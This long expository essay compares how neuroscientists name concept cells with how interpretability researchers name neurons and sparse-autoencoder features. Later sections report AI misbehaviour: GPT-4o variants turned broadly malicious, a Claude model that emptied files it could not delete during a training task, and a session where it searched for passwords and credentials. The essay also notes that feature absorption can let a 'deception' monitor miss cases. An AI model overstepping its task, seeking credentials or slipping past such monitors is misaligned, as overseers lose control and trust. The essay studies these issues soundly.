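Pronouns are perhaps the most demanding test, because the word "she" does not identify the person by itself. Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus while patients read short passages, such as one in which Shrek and Jennifer Aniston walk into a bar and "she" sits down. Neurons selective for a particular name became active again at a pronoun that referred to the same person. The effect of a pronoun depended on the sentence before it, so these neurons were responding to the person the patient had in mind. This result strongly supports calling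 them concept cells, but it does not show how many other concepts would activate the same neuron.

### Stories, questions and a feature film

If a concept cell's firing can be interpreted on its own, it should mean the same thing in different contexts. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients in London and Buenos Aires. For each patient, they picked two people or places to which the patient's neurons responded and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who compliments the patient's shirt.

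Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places as the patients learned the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. When the patients retold the stories without seeing the pictures, the team could examine 22 of these units, and none responded differently to the two stories. A program that used all the recorded neurons correctly identified the person in a story 84 per cent of the time, but identified which of the two stories it was only 46 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The similar responses to both stories were unexpected because neurons in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys commonly change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes.

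In a larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found more influence of context. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pairs of pictures. Before each pair, the patients were asked a question, such as which thing was bigger or which they liked better. The picture affected 597 neurons and the question affected 200, with 73 in both groups. One neuron responded to a picture of a hamburger, and responded more strongly when the question was which thing the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

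About 12 per cent of the neurons that distinguished between pictures also depended on the question, compared with 3 per cent in the story experiment. The two results don't clearly conflict. If 12 per cent of such neurons were sensitive to context, a sample of 33 would include no more than one context-sensitive neuron about 8 per cent of the time. A question about what to compare may also affect neurons more than a change of story does. In both studies, most neurons that responded to a person or thing did so regardless of context, which supports the third claim. But the figures don't justify saying that context never matters, especially in the hippocampus, where the question affected 21 per cent of the picture neurons in the larger study.

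Concept cells are much harder to find when people watch a film. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 2,286 neurons in 29 patients who watched all of *500 Days of Summer*. An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that individual neurons responded reliably to scene changes, while information about the characters was spread more widely across the population. Summer, one of the two main characters, is on screen for about half the film, so a neuron that responded to her would have had many chances to fire.

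The film is a harsh test. The researchers chose it because its cast was largely unknown in Germany, whereas concept cells usually respond to people the patient already knows. Nobody had screened the patients beforehand for characters their neurons responded to. And if sparseness is 0.54 per cent, only about 12 of the 2,286 neurons should respond to any one character, fewer than one for every two patients. The result therefore fits the view that concept cells exist and are sparse. But it does show that few neurons picked at random will respond like the Halle Berry neuron during a film, and that the morning screening session is a large part of why that neuron became famous.

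*Decoding of human identity by computer vision and neuronal vision* also studied populations rather than single concept cells, using 385 neurons from nine patients who watched an episode of the series *24*. Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so a program trained on one frame and tested on the next can score well without having learned anything general about a character. Darcher and colleagues recommend leaving 32 seconds of film between the parts used for training and testing.

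### Why the discoverers reject the name

Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote in the 2005 paper that they did not mean to imply that single neurons code uniquely for one thing. Some of their units responded to two people, and they could test only a tiny fraction of the possible stimuli. They also thought that finding effective pictures in such short sessions suggested that each cell might respond to more than one thing. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, which the discoverers wrote, similarly argues that because an electrode samples very few neurons, if one of them fires to Jennifer Aniston, others almost certainly do too.

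Their further reason is that a grandmother cell is supposed to recognise your grandmother, but concept cells respond too late for that. They usually begin to fire about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, and Mormann (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of perception and memory in the human medial temporal lobe*, notes that this is far longer than it takes to recognise an object. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally, but they have severe trouble forming new memories. If Lettvin's surgeon had removed Portnoy's concept cells, Portnoy might well have still recognised his mother but had trouble remembering her latest visit.

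Researchers therefore tend to see concept cells as building blocks for memories of events. Their firing during recall fits this view well. So does *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, which found signs of sparse coding in the hippocampus for items that people later remembered, but not for those they forgot. The evidence is still mostly correlational. Nobody has silenced the neurons for one concept in a person to see which memories are impaired, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow it.

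"Concept cell" is a better name than "grandmother cell" because it doesn't imply how many cells respond to a concept or how many concepts a cell responds to. It still requires a test for which cells qualify, and researchers differ in how strictly they apply the name. Niediek and colleagues found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, after leaving out 25 that responded to more than one. They called all 314 "selective neurons" and reserved "concept cell" for the 86 that also responded to the written name.

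The names of individual cells are much less reliable. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is named for the pictures that happened to excite it, out of about 90 shown to one patient in a hospital one morning. If the experimenters had shown that patient more of the cast of *Friends*, they might have named the cell after the show.

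## How neurons and features in AI systems get their names

Researchers who study artificial neural networks adopted much of the physiologists' vocabulary and some of their methods. Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers can record every neuron at once and never lose one, but they still have to decide what to call each neuron.

### What an activation is

An artificial neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, much like the filter model of a simple cell, and often sets negative sums to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, the counterpart of a firing rate. Unlike a spike count, the activation is the same every time the network receives the same input.

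A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these activations to brain activity and notes that both are hard to decode.

Nobody chooses what the neurons in the middle of a network respond to. Training adjusts the weights until the output is good, but doesn't record what any neuron is for. If researchers could name the parts correctly, they could check how a model reached an answer, or watch for signs of deception while the model is running.

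### The cat neuron

In an early and famous case, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) looked for a grandmother cell in a machine. Their paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, cites "grand-mother neurons" as its inspiration. They trained a network on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned only to reproduce its input from a sparse internal description.

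They then reversed the physiologist's procedure, starting with a name and looking for a neuron to fit it. They showed the network 37,000 pictures, about 35 per cent of them faces, and tried 20 thresholds on each neuron to see how well it separated faces from everything else. The best neuron was right 81.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of search for cat faces found the "cat neuron", which was right about 75 per cent of the time.

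That score is modest, because always answering "no cat" would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the neuron made only about 28 per cent fewer errors than that. The score is also slightly inflated, because Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the same pictures they scored it on. Better evidence for the name comes from a computer search for the neuron's preferred stimulus, which produced an image resembling a cat's face.

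### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested a more modest name, "curve detector", much more thoroughly. They studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation, and they concentrated on one called 3b:379.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the response and showed that it was caused by the curves in the pictures. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations, and those with clear curves were mostly the ones that had activated the neuron strongly.

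Next the researchers drew their own curves, a method they took from experiments on biological neurons. Simple drawings, varied in orientation and curvature, produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. They also drew angles to check whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles excited it less than curves, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. *Curve Detectors* is unusual in combining the natural and artificial stimuli that physiologists had argued over. Tuning curves also came directly from neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article on neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse, calls them a standard method in that field.

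Cammarata and colleagues distinguished several things that calling a neuron a curve "detector" can mean: it responds to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them, it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour or texture, and it has no other function. They also claimed that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

The claim about a second function is the hardest to establish, because strong activations are rare and weak ones are common. When the team weighted each picture by its activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output. Many of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, so the team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding curves. That may be right, but it means counting apparent false alarms as correct because of what is happening inside the network.

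The researchers admitted that some names are a matter of judgement. A neuron in the next layer looked like a detector of upward curves, except that it also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers preferred to describe it as a detector of tilted circles.

### The Spider-Man neuron

The comparison with concept cells came a year later, with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that two of the team found a "Spider-Man" neuron while looking through the pictures that activated CLIP's neurons most strongly. OpenAI said the neuron responded to the comic-book character, in costume or drawn, to a picture of a spider, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the Halle Berry neuron,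 which had also responded to photographs, a drawing and a name.

The resemblance is real, but "Spider-Man" is a narrow name for a neuron that also responds to ordinary spiders. OpenAI had better evidence that CLIP uses its "finance" neuron, which responded to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. When the team forced this neuron to fire, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank.

The team also looked for a San Francisco neuron, because CLIP could often recognize photographs taken there. They found none, and suspected that the network held this information in some other form, perhaps as a direction.

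### From neurons to directions

A direction is a particular mixture of neurons, such as three parts of one to four parts of another. Chang and Tsao's axis for a face cell was a direction in a space of faces. In an AI system, the space has one dimension for each activation in the list, and a feature is present to the extent that the list points in the feature's direction.

Researchers shifted their attention to directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the usual explanation, a hypothesis called superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles than it has dimensions, so many features can share the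 same neurons without much interference, provided that few are active at a time.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and that the directions for two of its features are:

- bridge = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- fog = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

A sentence about a bridge in fog has 10 units of the first and 5 of the second. The activations are then

10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (6, 11, 4)

The second neuron's activation of 11 is the sum of 8 from the bridge and 3 from the fog. Anyone trying to name that neuron from its strongest inputs would find a puzzling mix of bridges and fog.

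### The sparse autoencoder

In a real model, researchers see only lists like (6, 11, 4) and have to work out the directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe one with four parts:

1. The encoder calculates a strength for each feature. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and turns negative results into zero.
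2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original list.
3. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.
4. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant, λ, that the researchers choose.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the error and the penalty together as small as possible:

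cost = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of strengths)

Here x is the original list and x̂ is the reconstruction. The formula assumes every direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by using smaller strengths and longer directions.

The table compares three ways of describing the foggy bridge, with λ set to 1.

| Description | Error | Sum of strengths | Cost |
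|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of bridge and 5 of fog | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 12.4 of bridge only | 19.2 | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| 6, 11 and 4 of the separate neurons | 0 | 21 | 21 |

Describing the list neuron by neuron is as accurate as using the two features, but it incurs a larger penalty because more terms are active. Over millions of examples, this penalty favours directions that describe each input with few active features, though those directions may not mean anything to a person.

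The bridge and fog directions overlap, which makes it harder for the encoder to tell them apart. Fog alone, at a strength of 5, gives the activations (0, 3, 4). If the encoder used the bridge direction as its weights, it would give a bridge reading of 2.4 even with no bridge present. Subtracting a constant of 2.4 would remove this error, but would also lower the reading for a bridge in clear weather from 10 to 7.6.

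Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

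The features were easier to interpret than neurons. The 50 random neurons that Templeton and colleagues inspected typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Most of the features checked also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of them, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder delivers millions of numbered features without names. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe the standard way to label them, which Bills and colleagues first proposed for neurons in 2023:

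1. Run a large body of text through the model and record how active the feature is on each token.
2. Collect passages that activate it, usually the strongest.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A person can also do this.
4. Give the description to another language model and ask it to predict the feature's activations on new passages.
5. Score the description by how well the predictions match.

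The last two steps improve on most physiology because they test a name on inputs that weren't used to choose it. How strict the test is depends on the new passages. Suppose a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the test uses 50 passages that activate it and 50 taken at random from the web. The description "bridges" would score about as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge", because random web pages seldom mention any bridge. The test would need passages about other bridges to show which description is more accurate.

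Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new text that should activate a given feature, using real examples as a guide. When they also gave the model the feature's automatic description, the new text became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Choosing features from a huge set also makes it easy to mistake a chance result for a preference, as when a physiologist picks the best of fifty stimuli. If a researcher searches 32,000 features for one that tracks positive film reviews, and a useless feature has a one in 20 chance of passing the test, about 1,600 useless features would pass. Enkhbayar corrected for this in a small model and found that only 129 of the 512 most active features carried reliable information about whether a review was positive. The other 383 may well have represented something else.

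### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known named feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took example passages from the 20 that activated it most, and all the examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded strongly to the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Like a concept cell that responds to both a person's face and their written name, the feature can't depend on any one visual or verbal pattern.

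To measure specificity, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade about 1,000 activations of its Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that clearly fits the description. Strong activations scored very well, but weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

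Templeton and colleagues listed several possible reasons for the weak activations, all of which fit the same list of top passages. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, which is very close to Barlow's proposal for sensory neurons. The feature might stand for a broader idea of which the bridge is the central example. Overlap with other directions might cause false alarms, as in the fog example, or the name might be slightly wrong.

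They also tested whether the model uses the feature by holding it at ten times its highest normal activation while the model answered questions. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, although the activation was far outside the normal range, much as it is when researchers pass a current through a face patch.

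They acknowledged that they had found sensitivity difficult to measure. They also wrote that they "caution not to read too much into the mere existence of" features for lying or seeking power, since a model can represent the concept of lying without actually lying.

### Toxic personas and guilty features

Laboratories have since given features more ambitious names. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. They tested which of these made the original model malicious when strengthened and made the retrained model behave better when weakened. After these tests, they read the passages that most activated the successful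 features, and they named the most effective one "toxic persona".

This name has better support than most because the evidence that the model uses the feature came first. But the experiment supports "a feature that promotes malicious answers" more directly than "persona", which came from reading the passages. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the same mixture of reading by hand and automatic description by GPT-5.

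In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. During one training task, a fault left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model planned this. Lettvin and his colleagues had been embarrassed to describe single neurons with words like "newness", and "guilt" implies much more. The activations resembled those produced by passages about guilt, but this doesn't show that the model felt guilt, or even that it had classed emptying the files as wrong.

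Anthropic's researchers addressed part of this problem. Before reviewing transcripts flagged by such features, they removed groups in which a feature was active because the model was "simply reading text about the associated concept" or writing fiction about it.

A feature's effects can also contradict its name. In a session where the model was searching for passwords and other credentials, Anthropic strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", and the model searched less and refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered doing it. Anthropic suggested that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. A label based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly could easily describe only the act.

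### Beside the physiologist's procedure

The naming procedure resembles the one physiologists used, but almost every step is easier.

| Step | Physiologist | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | A limited set, usually artificial | A huge body of ordinary text or images |
| Record | One or a few cells, with repeats because responses vary | Every feature at once, without repeats |
| Find the best input | Peak of a tuning curve | Top of a ranked list |
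| Choose a name | Own judgement | A person or a language model |
| Test use | Drugs, lesions or currents that affect many cells | Set one feature to any value |

The ranked list shows only the strongest activations, while a tuning curve also shows the moderate ones. Moderate activations can carry most of the information, but they don't influence the name unless someone samples them separately.

A feature is also partly a product of the autoencoder and its training, whereas a ganglion cell exists whether or not anyone records from it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features from an autoencoder with some 4,000 features also appeared in every larger one compared, up to 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared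 between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Many features therefore seem to reflect something stable in the model, while others depend on the researchers' choice of autoencoder and training text.

Even a perfect autoencoder might divide a model into misleading features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that some concepts form curves or surfaces instead of single directions, such as the days of the week, which form a loop. An autoencoder may cover such a shape with several features that each respond to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues warn that interpreting these features one at a time can suggest a false meaning. Interpreting the eye's three types of cone one at a time can mislead in the same way.

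Using ordinary text addresses the old complaint that experimenters tested cells only on spots and bars, but it brings back Rust and Movshon's objection that the parts of a natural stimulus tend to occur together. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge also tend to mention San Francisco, and photographs of round curves often show clocks, so a ranked list can't show which one the feature depends on.

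Researchers choose between possible names for a feature as physiologists do for a neuron, by making their own stimuli. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out "typing errors" as a name. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing was misspelt, so they named it for errors in code. When they strengthened the feature while the model was processing a correct program, the model produced an error message.

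## Whether AI feature names hold on other inputs

Researchers usually test a feature's description on new passages from the same body of text that suggested it. Passages from a different body of text make a harder test. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran this harder test on neurons in BERT, a Google language model, before sparse autoencoders were commonly used on language models.

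### One neuron, three names

The team gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used in a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence with 768 activations, one per neuron. For a given neuron, they ranked the sentences in each collection separately by its activation and read the top ten.

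Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date, and in the novels, to sentences about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each collection suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names have nothing in common. Hartline and Lettvin had likewise given the same frog fibres two names, after testing them with flashing lights and with moving objects. The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

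Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked how readily people find patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron, the ones that scored highest along a random direction, or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the random samples. The annotators therefore weren't simply imagining patterns, but they found them about as often for random directions, which there was no reason to think meant anything, as for neurons.

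This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close to one another and to share a topic or form. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest questions on Quora have little in common with the furthest sentences in a novel. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most may therefore reflect the collection more than the neuron.

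Some meanings did carry over between collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, this happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed the trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Because this method uses the whole range of activations, like a tuning curve, the team found stable meanings that they would probably have missed by looking only at the top ten sentences.

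### How often a feature misses its own kind of text

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate the meanings that single neurons mix, so their features should do better than BERT's neurons. Tian and colleagues measured one part of this, sensitivity, in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled from the rest with a preference for strong activation.
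2. Show these to a language model, without any description of the feature, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and record whether the feature becomes active.
4. Take the share that activate it as the feature's sensitivity.

If the examples all mention watermelons, the language model writes new sentences about watermelons, and a sensitive feature should respond to nearly all of them. This test is easy to pass because the new sentences closely resemble the examples. A feature that fails it would also fail under any other name that fits its examples.

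In an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. These scores are rough because each feature was tested on only ten passages. A feature that responds to 80 per cent of such passages has about a 3 per cent chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten, so chance probably accounts for some of the 82, but such a feature would hardly ever respond to two or fewer.

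The language model might have written poor imitations, so people compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79 per cent of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83 per cent for passages that had activated the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew. With 65,000 features, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on how many features could be active at once. With a million, it was between 0.85 and 0.87, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The same trend appeared in seven designs of autoencoder. These averages cover only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that still responded when the passage was cut short. These conditions excluded 79 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoders, including all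 the rarely active ones, so the average over all features could be quite different.

### Why "starts with S" is silent on "short"

One cause of missed passages is well understood. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is clear. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations on the next word.

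Feature 6510 in one autoencoder looked like a detector of words that start with S. It responded to most of these words but not to "short", although the model could spell it. Feature 1085 responded to "short" instead, and its top examples were all variants of that word.

The researchers then checked which feature was providing the first letter. Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. The feature's direction contained a component of "starts with S" about a fifth as large as in feature 6510. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed only that component and repeated the test, zeroing feature 1085 no longer had a significant effect. They called this absorption because the specific feature had absorbed part of the general one.

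The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and the word "short" has one unit of each. An autoencoder can describe it in two ways, both without error:

| Description of the word "short" | Error | Sum of strengths | Cost, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of "starts with S" and 1 of "short" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 of one direction that combines them | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

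The combined direction lets the autoencoder represent "short" with one active feature instead of two, with no loss of accuracy, because "short" always starts with S. Feature 6510 must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of the S direction. In a small artificial example with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

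Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Sparser autoencoders tended to produce first-letter features that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while features from denser ones caught more words but were wrong more often. A physiologist faces a similar trade-off when choosing how many spikes count as a response.

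Absorption makes it risky to monitor a model with named features. A feature labelled "deception" might miss a common kind of deception because that kind has its own feature. Its top examples would all still show deception, so nobody would notice the gap by reading them.

### Readable names from a random network

A feature's name can also be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Such a model can't write a sentence, so its features can't reflect anything it has learned about language.

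The team used Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions from the start of training and versions whose weights they had replaced with random ones of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained models noise, so that a word had no consistent representation from one occurrence to the next. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, and a language model then used each description to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature.

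Descriptions of features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained networks, particularly in the larger models, while scores in the control were near chance. A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, and most words are rare, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for a word such as "often". The description "the word 'often'" would be correct and would predict new activations well, but it would describe the text as filtered through an arbitrary network.

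The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, while those in the random networks still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture what a trained model has learned, even though the average score doesn't show it. They also cite an earlier study of chess models in which trained networks gave much better features than random ones.

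A feature from a random network can pass three of the four tests. It can be sensitive and specific, and its name can predict its activations on new text. It can't pass the fourth, the test of use, because the network doesn't do anything useful with it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They either fixed some parts at random values or kept the feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard designs reconstructed the data fairly well but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones.

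The interpretability comparison is less damaging than it seems for the mildest handicap, which let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with it, where 1 means the two are identical, so an autoencoder with this handicap could still learn a good deal. The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss because the researchers knew which features were missing.

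### Training the same autoencoder twice

Training starts from random weights, so one can retrain the same autoencoder from a different start and see whether the same features return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same model and the same text in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for reconstructing them, and they counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart was at least 0.7 in both.

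Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on a small Pythia model, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Those with 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. A researcher who trained only the other autoencoder might have missed it.

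These description scores come from 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. As with the invented bug cell, an even split makes any name for something rare look more accurate than it is.

An older kind of autoencoder, trained with the sparsity penalty described earlier, gave more consistent features than the newer kind, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training increased the overlap, and using more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

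### Replies and improved methods

Two training runs of an autoencoder can produce different features without either set being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours on a curved surface. One run might cover part of that surface with a feature for orange and another for yellow, while a second run puts the boundary at a different shade. Both could reconstruct the surface equally well. The name "yellow" would then be roughly right for one feature in each run, but many shades would activate only one of the two.

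Features may also be more stable than the neurons they replace. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks from different random starts to represent 64 known features with at most 32 neurons. In the largest networks, both members of a pair represented nearly all the features but spread them over their neurons differently, so few neurons had a good match in the other network. Features from sparse autoencoders matched much better, and they also matched better than neurons in the deep layers of networks trained on photographs. In that setting, a name may fail to carry over to another network because a single neuron is the wrong unit to describe, and autoencoders help.

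Peng and colleagues reply that if a model is built from a fixed set of features, small autoencoders should find the most common ones first and larger ones should add rarer ones. They found that about 70 per cent of a small autoencoder's features persist in every larger one, which supports this. They also predict that general features lost through splitting or absorption will return once the autoencoder is large enough.

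The researchers traced a feature for the prefix "a". In an autoencoder with 512 features, it activated on between 88 and 100 per cent of cases for each of four longer prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent still activated on every "ah" but on only 24 per cent of "ab", 34 per cent of "ap" and 39 per cent of "as", and these three prefixes now had their own features. In still larger autoencoders, the general feature recovered. The drop also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use more features at once, which fits Chanin's explanation that the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

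Larger autoencoders also separated some meanings that smaller ones combined. In an autoencoder with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. An autoencoder with 131,072 features had separate features for these, whose names would be much easier to justify.

This is encouraging, but it conflicts with the evidence that sensitivity falls as autoencoders grow. The number of active features may account for part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues increased it along with the size of the autoencoder, and Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity when more features could be active. Peng and colleagues also used models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and their result may not carry over to models that generate text. Tian and colleagues also tested the Matryoshka autoencoder, which was designed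 to fix the problems of large autoencoders, and found that its sensitivity still fell with size.

Another approach is to name combinations of features instead of single features. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask whether some combination of features is active on exactly that set. Suppose one feature responds to tigers and cars and another to tigers and zebras. The name "tiger" fits neither feature alone, but the two are active together only on tigers. Requiring several features to be active at once can improve specificity, but it cannot increase sensitivity and may reduce it.

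### What steering adds

Researchers steer a model by raising or lowering a feature's activation as the model runs. This can show whether the feature makes the model more likely to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge or about San Francisco, which researchers can't tell from the passages that activate it most. Steering tests a unit's effect on later units, which Lehky and Sejnowski called its projective field and which a ranked list of examples doesn't show.

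A feature's effect on the output isn't enough to confirm its name. For example, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview made the model more cautious. Steering experiments also need a comparison with other directions. When Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features allow precise edits to a model, their handicapped autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. An edit that works is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

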